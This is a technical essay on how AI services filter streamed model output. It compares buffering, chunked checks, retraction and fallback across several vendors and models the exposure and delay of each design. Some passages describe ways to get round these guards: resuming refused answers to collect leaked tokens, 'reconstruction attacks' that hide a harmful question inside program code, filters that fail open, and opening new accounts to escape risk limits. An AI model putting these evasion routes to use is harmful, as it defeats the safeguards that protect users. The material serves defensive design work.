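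NeMo Guardrails also checks the full answer before release unless the developer enables streaming. With streaming on, stream_first is on by default, so the client receives each chunk before the guard has checked it. NVIDIA's blog post says tokens go to the user as the model generates them, but according to the configuration guide, the toolkit collects 200 tokens, releases them, and then checks them. If the guide is right, the default settings make the user wait four seconds for unchecked text. The blog post also says that chunk-by-chunk validation keeps partial outputs from exposing unsafe content. This is true only with stream_first turned off, and NVIDIA concedes elsewhere in the post that objectionable text may already have reached the user.

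### Two sample streams from Azure

Microsoft publishes two sample streams from the Asynchronous Filter. They contain two main kinds of message, one for text and one for verdicts, and the verdict messages are called annotations. Each annotation on the answer gives three character positions, counted from the beginning of the prompt. The verdict applies to the text between start_offset and end_offset. The third position, check_offset, shows how much text the service has fully moderated so far, and it never decreases.

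In the first sample, the user asks "What is color?" The service reports that the prompt passed and starts sending the answer token by token. It then sends an annotation rating the text from position 44 to 198 as safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The annotation's check_offset is still 44, so the service has rated these 154 characters before it has finished moderating any of them. Later annotations can cover the same text again.

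When the model finishes, the service sends finish_reason "stop", which ordinarily means the answer is complete. Another annotation then arrives, covering positions 44 to 571, and a client that closed the connection at "stop" would miss it. A client also can't wait for check_offset to reach 571 before trusting the text, because the last value sent is 506. The client has to read until the stream ends.

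In the second sample, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts to supply them. The first annotation on the answer covers positions 65 to 1,056 and rates the text safe in the same four categories. The next message covers the same range, reports that it contains protected text, and ends the answer with finish_reason "content_filter". By then, the client has received nearly 1,000 characters of the song. A "safe" annotation therefore doesn't clear the text, because another classifier may still flag it.

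Removing the whole answer is simpler and safer than using the start and end positions to redact exactly the right text. Microsoft describes these positions as coarse, and they seem to count characters that the developer never sees. The two prompts are 14 and 33 characters long, but the first annotated ranges start at 44 and 65, about 30 characters later. Formatting that the service adds around the prompt would explain the difference. If a client subtracted only the length of the prompt to locate the range, it would leave the first 30 or so characters of the lyrics on the screen.

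### Holding back only the beginning

Cisco's DefenseClaw, a proxy that relays messages between an application and a model service, comes closest to fragment-free forwarding. According to Cisco, in the mode that blocks harmful text, the proxy holds the answer until it has 1,024 bytes or the answer ends, then scans the text and releases it. It scans again whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters.

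DefenseClaw's 1,024 bytes is a default that the operator can change, whereas Ethernet's 64 bytes follow from the timing of collisions. About 190 harmless words would fill the first buffer, so it gives no protection against an answer that becomes dangerous several paragraphs in. DefenseClaw has one advantage over a fragment-free switch because it examines the contents of its buffer, while the switch doesn't examine its 64 bytes.

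The scans during the stream, including the first one, check only for fixed text patterns that indicate serious violations. DefenseClaw can also use a language model as a judge, but Cisco considers it too slow for repeated checks and runs it only before the model starts or after it finishes. A paraphrased violation that matches no pattern can therefore reach the user in full before the judge checks it.

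The proxy is stricter with tool calls, which are the model's requests for the application to do something, such as run a program or send a message. DefenseClaw streams the text but holds every tool call until the answer is complete and the call has passed inspection. The application can hide a sentence it has already displayed, but it may have no way to reverse an action. Bedrock's guardrail doesn't evaluate the arguments of the model's tool calls, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, so a developer has to check them separately.

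The table converts the published settings into tokens, at four characters per token, and into the time a model takes to generate them at 50 tokens a second.

| Setting | Published figure | Tokens | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure asynchronous: furthest a signal may lag | about 1,000 characters | 250 | 5 s |
| DefenseClaw: first block held | 1,024 bytes | 256 | 5.1 s |
| DefenseClaw: gap between later scans | 500 characters | 125 | 2.5 s |
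| NeMo Guardrails: chunk | 200 tokens | 200 | 4 s |
| Bedrock agents: checking interval | 50 characters | 12 | 0.25 s |

Larger chunks make the reader wait longer if the service checks text before releasing it, or expose the reader to more unchecked text if it releases first. With NeMo's 200-token chunks, turning on stream_first shortens the wait but lets the reader see text before it has been checked.

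### How much of the answer a signal covers

A client that receives a stop signal needs to know how much text to discard, and the services differ on this.

| Service | Signal | Text it covers | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure asynchronous | finish_reason "content_filter" with offsets | A range of characters | Redact the range |
| Bedrock | stopReason "guardrail_intervened" | A blocked answer, or a usable one with details masked | Find out which |
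| NeMo Guardrails | Error object in the stream | No range given | Decide what to remove |
| DefenseClaw | Message in the format of ordinary output | No range given | Recognise the message |
| Gemini API | Error event | The whole response | Clear anything already shown |
| Anthropic | stop_reason "refusal" | All partial output | Discard it and reset the conversation |

Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the stream then ends with stop_reason "refusal" and, where they apply, a policy category and a short explanation. The partial text stays in the message, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat it as incomplete and discard it. This refusal signal is similar to a network error mark because it invalidates all the text before it, including any harmless sentences.

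Google also treats the answer as a unit. Google's *Safety settings*, which covers the programming interface for its Gemini models, says that the service returns an error instead of the blocked content. In a stream, the error arrives as an event, which can't by itself remove text the client has already received. On Google's cloud platform, the service gives a reason for the block, such as SAFETY for harmful content or RECITATION for possible copying. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says that the filter then clears the field that holds the response.

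Users don't always want the whole answer removed. In *Strongly recommend optimizing 'Content blocked'!*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that a safety stop late in a long response replaced the whole response with an error. The interface used to stop at that point and leave the earlier text visible. In another thread on the forum, *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a developer asks how to handle answers that suddenly stop. The reply leaves the choice to the developer, whose application might erase everything, as the reply says the Gemini app does, or keep the text and explain that it can't continue.

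In synchronous mode, Bedrock returns "guardrail_intervened" both when it blocks an answer and when it only masks a name in an otherwise usable one. A client that discarded every answer with this signal would throw away good text. To distinguish the two cases, the developer has to turn on tracing, which records in detail what the guard did. But AWS warns that the trace contains the unmasked values, so it needs the same protection as other sensitive data.

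### If the client ignores the signal

On a network, the receiving hardware normally discards a frame marked as corrupt before any application sees it, and it can use its own checksum to catch a corrupt frame that wasn't marked. An AI client usually has no safety check of its own, so it depends on the service to report violations, and the developer has to write the code that acts on those reports.

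A small omission in the code that displays the stream can leave harmful text on the screen. AWS's sample program for streamed conversations prints each piece of text as it arrives, then the stop reason at the end. The sample runs in synchronous mode, so the guard has already checked the text. If a developer switched it to asynchronous mode and changed nothing else, a harmful passage would stay visible with "guardrail_intervened" printed below it. NVIDIA's short example for NeMo Guardrails prints everything in the stream, so after a violation it would also print the error object.

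Ordinary monitoring can miss the signal too. Web services attach a numerical status to each response, and operators often watch for a rise in error codes. Anthropic points out that a refusal has status 200, which means success, so a system that counts only errors will miss it. The company advises developers to track refusals separately. DefenseClaw sends its block message in the model provider's usual format and then ends the stream normally, so a client that doesn't recognise the message may treat it as the end of the answer.

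Ignoring the signal can also affect the rest of the conversation, whereas a bad frame on a network doesn't affect later frames. Applications usually send a model the earlier messages along with each new one. After a streaming refusal, Anthropic requires the developer to remove or rephrase the turn that caused it, or clear the history, because continuing without a reset leads to more refusals. The company's sample code clears the whole history, which is easy to program but makes the user start again.

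### When no verdict arrives

A missing stop signal doesn't always mean the text passed. If Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, Microsoft completes the request without filtering. The response has a success status, and an error object in the filtering results shows that the filter didn't run. Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. A client that looks only for finish_reason "content_filter" would treat the unfiltered answer as clean.

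Google's Model Armor, a service that checks text sent to it by applications, can also leave text unchecked. It added streaming in preview in May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* describes two modes. Buffered mode collects all the chunks and checks them together, up to a token limit. Real-time mode checks each chunk individually as it arrives, with no limit on the total, so answers over the buffered limit can only be checked one chunk at a time.

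Since July 2025, when text exceeds a filter's limit and the filter finds nothing malicious, Model Armor has returned a result that means "detection skipped" rather than "no match found". An application that only checks for matches would miss the difference. Google turns off Gemini's adjustable filters by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but its built-in protections against harms such as child abuse material always apply.

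If a service releases text first and the connection fails before the verdict arrives, the client is also left with unchecked text and no signal. A network frame that is cut short almost always fails its checksum, so the receiver discards it without a separate message. An AI client can copy this behaviour by treating every answer as unverified until it has received the final verdict and the stream has ended normally.

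### Refusing, regenerating or rerouting

A network recovers from a damaged frame by resending the same data, but Anthropic warns that a developer who resends a refused request to the same model will usually get another refusal. The cause usually remains, either in the request or in what the model tends to write in response.

The simplest recovery is to refuse and leave the next step to the user. Google's guide includes an example error message with instructions to modify the input and retry. Anthropic also lets a developer reroute the request to a different Claude model. If the developer sets the `fallbacks` option to "default", the service chooses a model based on the category of the refusal. The developer can instead name up to three models for the service to try in order. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers rerouting. If the fallback model is overloaded, the client gets the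 original refusal.

The service handles partial text differently depending on whether the developer is streaming. If the classifier intervenes before any output, the second model answers from the beginning, and the reader waits through both attempts. If it intervenes partway through a stream, the service inserts a block that marks the change of model, and the second model continues from the text already written. Anthropic states that everything the client has received remains valid. Without streaming, the service omits the partial text, and the second model starts again without seeing it.

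A streaming reader therefore keeps text that a non-streaming reader never sees, even though the same classifier stopped the same answer. Continuing from that text makes sense if the classifier was triggered by where the answer was heading, before anything harmful went out. If some harmful text had already gone out, the fallback leaves it in place and passes it to the next model as context. This resembles one of the actions Lenin and colleagues describe, replacing the rest of an answer with a safe completion, but here the second model may also refuse.

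Rerouting works partly because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do. A less capable model may be allowed to answer a question that a stronger one has to decline. The first refusal therefore depends partly on how much help that model could give, and the request itself may be acceptable. Network checksums have nothing comparable, because an undamaged frame is equally valid whichever device sends it.

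In Anthropic's own applications, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, are blocked instead. Developers using the programming interface have to set up rerouting themselves. After a conversation switches, the interface stores the choice for about an hour and normally sends later requests that allow fallback straight to the second model. This avoids paying for another likely refusal.

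Stopping a response late costs money as well as exposing text. When a model refuses partway through a stream, Anthropic charges for the prompt and the output already sent, then charges separately for the second model's answer. Microsoft also charges for the prompt and the generated tokens when its filter stops an answer.

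## Whether text can be taken back once shown

Whether streamed text can be retracted depends on what the receiver can still do with it after it arrives. A network device can discard a bad frame because it holds the whole frame and acts on the error mark. Streamed text goes to several kinds of receiver, and most don't meet those conditions.

| Receiver | What it can discard | Who makes sure it does |
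|---|---|---|
| Program that waits for the end signal | All of the text | The program's developer |
| Agent that acts on partial output | The text, but not every effect of acting on it | The agent's developer, with help from anyone the agent has dealt with |
| Cooperative reader | The copy on the screen, but not the memory | The client app, for the screen only |
| Listener | Speech that hasn't played yet | The client app |
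| Person who wants the text and records it | Nothing | Nobody |

### A program that waits for the end

A program can collect the whole answer and wait for the final verdict before using the text. If the verdict is bad, it can discard everything, provided it hasn't already logged the text or passed it to another program. This is full buffering on the client's side, and the service can't enforce it because the program runs on someone else's computer.

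Cryptographers face a similar problem with encrypted messages. Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short code that only someone with the secret key can compute, so that the receiver can detect tampering. Software can often decrypt the start of a message before it has checked the tag. The IETF's *RFC 9580*, the internet standard for OpenPGP encryption, requires software to stop with an error if the tag is wrong and not to release the decrypted data.

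*Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) shows what can happen when software releases text that hasn't passed its checks. In these attacks on encrypted email, an attacker altered a stolen message and sent it to the victim, whose mail program decrypted it and loaded outside content, such as images, while displaying it. The requests for that content carried the decrypted text to the attacker. OpenPGP already had a code for detecting alterations, but when the check failed, several mail programs showed a warning and displayed the message anyway. According to the EFAIL website, text could leak from 10 of the 28 programs tested with OpenPGP and 25 of the 35 tested with S/MIME, another email encryption standard. A warning does little good if the program has already sent the text to the attacker. A chat client that loads images or opens links while an answer is still streaming could have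 the same weakness.

Developers still disagree about how far to rely on the user. Openwall's *Encrypted message malleability checks are incorrectly enforced causing plaintext recovery attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker might trick a user of GnuPG, a widely used OpenPGP program, into decrypting a secret message and publishing it. GnuPG's reply of the same title objects that the user ignored a failed decryption, which defeats the purpose of the check. But the researchers had pointed out that an attacker can make the failure look like a harmless case of a message being cut short.

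It is safer if the application never receives unverified text. OSV's *GHSA-r38m-44fw-h886* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a cryptographic library that left decrypted text exposed when the tag was wrong. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.7 out of 10. The client library for an AI service could follow the same principle and return no text until the stream had ended and passed its safety checks.

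OpenPGP also has a safe way to stream. The sender divides the message into chunks, each with its own tag, and the receiving software may release each chunk after verifying it. A final tag lets the software confirm that nothing is missing from the end. The software must report an error as soon as it detects that the message is incomplete.

While the standard was in draft, one participant in the IETF mailing-list thread *AEAD Chunk Size* objected that it allowed chunks of up to 4 exabytes (4 billion gigabytes). Software can't hold that much data while it waits for a tag, so the participant expected programs to stream unverified text simply because they could. According to another message in the thread, the rule with small chunks could be "never release unauthenticated chunks, full stop".

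An AI service that checks each block of text before releasing it follows much the same rule, but a guard's approval is weaker than a valid tag because a later paragraph can make an approved one harmful. A valid tag shows that a chunk is genuine, whatever the later chunks contain.

Even cryptographic systems sometimes have to release plaintext before verifying it. *How to Securely Release Unverified Plaintext in Authenticated Encryption* (Andreeva, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2014) mentions devices with too little memory to hold a whole message and applications that have to process data in real time. A chat service can easily hold a 400-token answer, which takes up about 1,600 bytes, so only speed can justify releasing it early.

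Bozhko writes in *RFC 9771*, a 2025 guide to the properties of authenticated encryption, that a well-designed method can still prevent forgery when it releases decrypted text before verifying it, but can't provide confidentiality in the usual sense. Similarly, retracting streamed text can leave a correct transcript on the screen, but it can't make the removed text secret again.

### An agent that acts on partial output

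An AI agent uses a model's output to edit files, run commands or send messages, for example. If it starts before the output is complete, discarding the text doesn't undo those actions.

Researchers in fault-tolerant computing call this the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes groups of programs that periodically save their state so that they can return to it after a crash. Rolling back works inside the system, but a printer can't unprint a character and a cash machine can't take back the money it has dispensed. Before sending anything to the outside world, the system must be sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Otherwise it might return to a point before a withdrawal even though the customer already has the cash.

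An agent would roll back because of a late alarm from the guard instead of a crash. The corresponding rule is that the agent takes no outside action until the service can no longer retract the text that prompted it. A crash-tolerant system can act once the necessary records are in safe storage, but an agent may have to wait until the answer ends, because the guard can raise an alarm at any point before then.

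The agent can keep working while the guard checks. Elnozahy and colleagues contrast two ways of keeping the records needed for recovery. With pessimistic logging, a program waits until its records are safely stored before letting other programs or the outside world see its effects. With optimistic logging, it carries on while its records are still being stored, which makes normal operation faster but recovery more complicated. An agent could likewise draft an email during the check but wait for the verdict before sending it, much as DefenseClaw holds back tool calls.

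Rolling back becomes harder when agents pass text to one another. If a program returns to a state from before it sent a message, the recipient has to return to a state from before the message arrived. That may invalidate other messages, which forces more programs to roll back. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the domino effect, and in the worst case it takes the whole system back to the beginning. Programs can prevent it by coordinating their saved states. Agents run by different companies usually don't do this, so a retraction works only if every company that received the text cooperates.

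Trying again after a retraction can repeat an action that was already taken. *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020), which covers software for continuous flows of data, warns that a recovering system must not send the same output twice. Some systems number their records to track what they have already sent. An agent would need something similar to avoid paying an invoice twice when the model regenerates its answer.

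Numbering isn't enough if the new answer requires different actions. Crash recovery often replays the same events so that the program reaches the same state, but after a safety alarm the service needs a different answer. If the agent has already booked one hotel and the new answer recommends another, it has to cancel the first booking, which may cost money or be impossible.

### A reader who sees the answer disappear

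A client app can delete an answer while someone is reading it. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, *Fortune*, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this in its app and on its website in January 2025. When a user asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, DeepSeek's R1 model started to describe the 1989 massacre. The answer then disappeared, and the user saw a stock message that the question was beyond the chatbot's "current scope". When asked about the suppression of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, the model wrote several paragraphs on human rights violations before the same message replaced them.

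A smaller version of R1 running on a laptop answered both questions. It wasn't the same model, but its answers suggest that a separate check in the hosted service removed the text. The purpose here was political censorship of accurate information. A safety guard could remove text the same way, as Google's Gemini app apparently does with blocked answers.

Because text usually arrives faster than people read, the client may delete a harmful passage before the reader gets to it. Suppose the service has no lookahead window, and the reader starts at the first word and reads r tokens a second. The number of harmful tokens read before the deletion is then

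max(0, r · ((s + d)/v + t) − s),

where s, d, v and t are the onset, detection lag, model speed and guard time from the exposure formula. The part multiplied by r is the time from the first word to the alarm.

Azure's asynchronous filter, for example, can lag by about five seconds when text streams at 50 tokens a second. If the answer was harmful from the start, 250 tokens would have been released by the time the alarm arrived, but someone reading 5 tokens a second would have read only 25 of them. If the harm began after about token 28, this reader wouldn't have reached it yet. Deletion can therefore protect a cooperative reader much better than the exposure figure suggests.

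This estimate, like the earlier one for releasing text at reading speed, assumes that people read in order, but a familiar name or a shocking word can catch the eye anywhere on the screen.

### What people retain after a retraction

Some text, such as a false accusation or bad medical advice, causes harm when the reader believes it. Psychologists have found that information often continues to influence people's judgments after a retraction, which they call the continued influence effect.

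*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard experiment. Participants read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws it. Participants then answer questions that require them to draw conclusions, such as what could have caused the explosions.

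According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation*, people in experiments who read a false claim and then a correction usually rely on the claim less than those who get no correction, but often more than those who never saw the claim. The claim can still influence people who remember the correction.

*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 65 attempts to correct misinformation and found a moderate average effect on belief, with a correlation of r = 0.35. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Corrections worked better on misinformation invented for experiments (r = 0.48) than on real-world misinformation (r = 0.14). For health misinformation, the correlation was 0.27.

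Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, measured how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, they found a small remaining effect of r = −0.05, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). On average, corrections removed most, but not quite all, of the misinformation's influence.

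Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation and less well after a delay. This gives chat services some advantage, because a chatbot can withdraw its own statement within seconds. But corrections also work less well if the original source seemed credible or repeated the claim several times, and either could be true of a long, confident answer.

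Knowing the source matters too, but apparently only if readers learn it before they read the statement. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, asked 435 people to read a fictitious report about the shutdown of a waterworks. One statement blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and a later one withdrew the accusation. The researchers attributed each statement to a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, and revealed the source either just before the statement or after it.

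When participants knew the source beforehand, an accusation from a journalist had more lasting influence than one from a blogger, and a retraction from a journalist removed more of that influence. When they learned the source only afterwards, the source made no difference to the accusation's continued influence. Hey and colleagues conclude that people build a mental picture of the event as they read and don't fully revise it later. If people read chat answers the same way, a note saying the chatbot is unreliable on a topic should come before the answer.

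*Vaccination against misinformation* found that "inoculation", which prepares people to resist misinformation before they see it, reduces the continued influence effect. But in Walter and Murphy's analysis, forewarnings had less effect (r = 0.16) than rebuttals (r = 0.38). A label such as "still being checked" might help a little, but a good explanation after the deletion would probably help more.

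That explanation should include something to replace the deleted claim. Hey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a retraction worked better when it offered another cause for the event, although the retracted claim often kept some influence. DeepSeek's stock message is a poor retraction by this standard because it doesn't tell the reader whether the deleted text was false, dangerous or merely forbidden.

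Other results are more favourable to retraction. *Did he or didn’t he?* reports three experiments in which people read a damaging claim about a person and then a retraction. The claim strongly affected their impressions at first, but after the retraction one experiment found a small remaining effect and the other two found none. Researchers disagree about corrections of science misinformation. Butler and colleagues argue that such corrections are effective, while Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to*, defend the meta-analysis that Butler and colleagues criticised.

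All this evidence is indirect. Participants in these experiments read explicit corrections, whereas a chat app may delete text without comment. The experiments also measured whether people kept believing or relying on false claims, but a guard often flags text that is true. A correction can make someone doubt a false accusation, but it won't make them forget a working password or a distressing description.

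### When the answer is spoken

A client can't remove sound that someone has already heard. It can stop playback and follow it with a spoken correction, but others in the room may also have heard the original.

Speech does give the guard more time, because people speak much more slowly than models write. At about 150 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes two minutes to play. A model generating 50 tokens a second finishes the text in eight seconds, by which time the listener has heard about 20 words. A service that converts text into speech can therefore start speaking almost at once and still check the complete answer early in the playback. If the guard raises an alarm, the client has to discard any audio it has received but not played.

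Harmful content in the first 20 words can still get through. A listener can't skip ahead as a reader can, so it is easier to estimate reliably what a listener has heard than what a reader has read. The advantage of speech shrinks if the system generates it directly at about the speed it plays, because the guard then has little text or sound to check in advance.

### A person who wants to keep the text

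Deleting text after it has been shown does not keep it from a reader who is ready to save it. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a Reddit user who recorded the screen while DeepSeek's chatbot wrote about the "Tank Man" photograph from the Tiananmen Square protests. The app deleted the answer moments later, but other people could still watch the recording.

Someone who uses the programming interface doesn't need a recording, because their own program receives each piece of text and can save it. The service can send a stop signal telling the program to discard the text, but it can't check that the program has done so. In a network, by contrast, there is normally no reason for the receiving device to keep a damaged frame.

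A determined user can also keep trying and save whatever text each attempt releases. If each attempt exposed 15 harmful tokens and the next could resume where it stopped, 27 attempts would collect a 400-token answer. In practice, the model may refuse or write something different each time, and the service may notice the repeated alarms. Even so, low exposure per answer doesn't guarantee that one user's total exposure will be low.

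The service usually can't tell in advance which readers are recording the text. A retraction that works for nearly everyone can still fail in the most important cases, because people who deliberately asked for a dangerous answer are the most likely to keep it. Such material is safe only if the service never releases it.

### Which harms retraction can prevent

Removing forbidden text after it has been shown, as Microsoft advises for Azure's asynchronous mode, still helps most readers, who aren't trying to keep it. Unless they have already made a copy, they can't reread it, paste it into a document or forward it. Text left in a chat history might turn up months later, when nobody remembers that the service had stopped it.

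Readers can also infer from a deletion that something was wrong with the text. If the service just stops writing, they may think the connection failed and trust the part that arrived. A short notice prevents this, but it needs to distinguish factual mistakes from policy violations, because readers should disbelieve an incorrect dose but have no reason to doubt a correct fact that the policy forbids.

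How much deleting text protects people depends on how the text causes harm. Some harms happen as soon as someone reads a few words, while others require a complete set of instructions. The lengths in the table are rough illustrations.

| Content | Length needed to cause harm | Effect of stopping the stream | What deletion adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password or private address | Under 20 tokens | Often too late | Makes it harder to copy or remember |
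| A graphic description | One or two sentences | Prevents further detail | Spares people who haven't read it yet |
| A wrong dose of medicine | One sentence | Often too late | Can prevent harm if a correction arrives before the reader acts |
| A dangerous procedure with many steps | Hundreds of tokens | May leave it unusable | Removes the early steps, unless the reader saved them |

With an exposure of 15 tokens, a service would probably leak a whole password but only a small part of a long procedure. If the procedure needs 300 tokens to be useful, stopping the stream withholds most of it, so the result depends much less on whether the reader obeys the deletion.

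However, it is hard to determine how much text makes a procedure useful. One early sentence may contain the only step that the reader couldn't have found elsewhere, and an expert needs fewer steps than a beginner. A reader may also get the rest from another model. A list of stolen card numbers doesn't need to be complete, because each number is useful by itself.

Retraction is more likely to work for a wrong dose, because reading the number causes no injury and minutes or hours may pass before anyone takes the medicine. A prompt correction that gives the right dose can reach a cooperative reader in that time. The same text would be much more dangerous if it were sent to an agent that controls an infusion pump and acts on the number as soon as it arrives.

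## Combining a window with retraction: exposure and waiting time compared

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second and produces a 400-token answer in which the first 120 tokens are harmless and the rest are harmful. The guard needs 20 tokens of harmful text before it can flag the answer, and each check takes 36 milliseconds, the average Yu and colleagues used in their simulation of SentGuard. The other figures are illustrative. The guard flags the answer 1.79 seconds after the model starts writing, when the model has reached about token 143.

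| Design | First words appear after | Harmful tokens released | Harmful tokens on screen after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full buffering | 5.04 s | 0 | 0 |
| 30-token window alone | 0.39 s | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate release with retraction | 0.01 s | 23 | 0 |
| 30-token window with retraction | 0.39 s | 0 | 0 |

Full buffering makes the reader wait about 13 times as long as the window does, with no better protection. When the alarm comes, the window has released text up to about token 113, seven tokens before the harmful part starts, so there is nothing harmful to retract. Immediate release sends out 23 harmful tokens. A person reading 5 tokens a second would take 24 seconds to reach them, but the client deletes them in under two seconds. A program that saves each piece as it arrives, however, keeps all 23.

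Most of those 23 tokens come from the detection lag. Kavumba and colleagues divide the guard's time per decision by the model's time per token. Here that ratio is 2.9, so the guard's running time adds about three tokens. The researchers timed two Llama 3 models at 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds per token. The same guard would add about four tokens on the faster model and less than one on the slower. Speeding up a guard like this one saves a few tokens at most.

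Much more of the harmful text gets out when the signal is late. If the signal arrives 250 tokens after the onset, roughly the limit Microsoft sets for Azure's asynchronous filter, immediate release lets out 250 of the 280 harmful tokens before the client retracts the almost finished answer.

### When the guard is late

The window did well in the example because 30 tokens happened to be enough. The next table changes only the detection lag.

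| Detection lag | Exposure, no window | Exposure, 30-token window | Window needed for no exposure | Wait with that window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 23 | 0 | 23 tokens | 0.3 s |
| 50 tokens | 53 | 23 | 53 tokens | 0.7 s |
| 100 tokens | 103 | 73 | 103 tokens | 1.3 s |
| 200 tokens | 203 | 173 | 203 tokens | 2.6 s |
| 280 tokens (end of answer) | 280 | 250 | 280 tokens | 3.5 s |

A 30-token window covers lags of up to 27 tokens. Beyond that, each extra token of lag exposes one more token of harmful text.

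Suppose the guard detects 10% of harmful answers only after some of the harmful text has left the window. Full buffering would stop those answers before the reader saw anything, while the window would stop them partway. The two designs differ in protection only for this 10%.

SentGuard's results give a rough idea of whether 10% is realistic, although they are measured from the start of the answer rather than the onset. On average, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within about 20 tokens, about 7% more within about 60, and the remaining 2.6% later or never. Results also vary widely between guards. On WildGuardTest, where unsafe answers average over 450 tokens, SentGuard's first alarm came at chunk 2.6 on average, compared with chunk 13 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and chunk 18 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that Yu and colleagues used as a guard.

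For these late answers, a window alone stops the stream but leaves as many as 250 harmful tokens on the screen, and retraction clears them. Retraction adds nothing to the wait, but it makes false alarms more annoying because the client deletes a good half-answer that the reader could have kept. A service could limit this by deleting text only when the guard places the start of the harmful content in text the service has already released.

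### Ten million answers

Suppose a service sends 10 million answers, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the guard wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. If the guard eventually flags all 1,000 harmful answers but flags 10% of them late, about 100 partly leak through the window. The guard also interrupts about 100,000 safe answers.

The harm rate is realistic for a single kind of violation. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations, then labelled the results automatically. It estimated that, without the surrounding safeguards, 8.6 in 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy and about 70 in 100,000 would break its policy on sexual content. A guard that covers many policies would therefore have to catch more than 1,000 harmful answers in 10 million.

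False alarm rates vary much more. SentGuard's 7.41% on test sets would mean 741,000 interruptions, while the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their much narrower weapons safeguards would mean 5,000.

Errors that every design shares don't favour any of them. Suppose the guard never recognises 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers. Full buffering releases those 200 whole after five seconds, and a window also releases them whole. The guard still recognises 800, 80 of them late, so full buffering now prevents 80 partial leaks instead of 100. A weak guard is therefore a poor argument for full buffering, because waiting prevents fewer leaks when the guard recognises fewer harmful answers.

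False alarms cancel out in the same way only if the guard runs on the same schedule in each design. A window needs repeated checks, which stop more safe answers than a single check at the end. If repeated checks raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, the window would interrupt 100,000 more safe answers than full buffering, or 1,000 for every partial leak. Avoiding those interruptions could then be a bigger advantage of full buffering than reducing leaks.

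The drawback of full buffering is that it adds 4.65 seconds to each answer, or about 12,900 hours over 10 million answers. It prevents 100 partial leaks, so preventing each one takes 129 hours of waiting, spread over 100,000 readers. That is a lot of waiting to keep an insult off someone's screen, but very little to withhold the key step in making a weapon.

### Changing the buffer with the risk

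An AI service could buffer the full answer after a suspicious prompt and release text sooner otherwise. Adaptive switches similarly hold whole frames only on ports with many errors. A port returns to cut-through forwarding when its error rate falls, according to course material from the University of Tartu.

The table assumes that a quick check flags 2% of prompts and that those prompts lead to 90% of the harmful answers. It applies these figures to the same 10 million answers.

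| Policy | Average wait for first words | Harmful answers released in part |
|---|---|---|
| Full buffering for everyone | 5.04 s | 0 |
| 30-token window for everyone | 0.39 s | 100 |
| Full buffering if flagged, immediate release otherwise | 0.11 s | 100 |
| Full buffering if flagged, 30-token window otherwise | 0.48 s | 10 |

Fully buffering responses to flagged prompts and using a window for the rest cuts partial leaks by nine-tenths compared with using a window for every response, and raises the average wait by less than a tenth of a second. Releasing responses to unflagged prompts immediately is faster, but it exposes part of every harmful answer to a prompt that the check failed to flag.

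The figure of 10 is probably too low. It assumes that the guard is late for 10% of the harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts, but those answers are the most likely to turn harmful without warning. Attackers also write prompts to look innocent. Cunningham and colleagues describe "reconstruction attacks", which scatter a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to piece it together. These attacks often became detectable only after the model began to respond.

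The service must therefore be able to change the buffer mid-answer, and OpenAI introduced a system with this ability alongside GPT-5.6. For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal activations as it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the service pauses the stream while a separate check examines the text, then either blocks the answer or resumes streaming.

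The pause makes a slow, careful check much safer to use. If the check takes two seconds, a service that kept streaming at 80 tokens a second would release another 160 tokens before the verdict. With the pause it releases none, so the exposure depends on how soon the first classifier triggers the pause. If one answer in 20 triggers a two-second pause, the average added delay is a tenth of a second per answer.

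OpenAI's layered monitoring recognised 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. These offline tests measured recognition, not how much text a user would have received before a pause.

Risk can also be assigned to an account, which is closer to how a switch treats a port. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter limit on cybersecurity help for accounts the company considers higher risk, along with monitoring that uses more context. This addresses the user who collects a forbidden answer a few tokens at a time, since repeated alarms can tighten the limits. But unlike a faulty cable, an attacker can hide a bad record by opening a new account.

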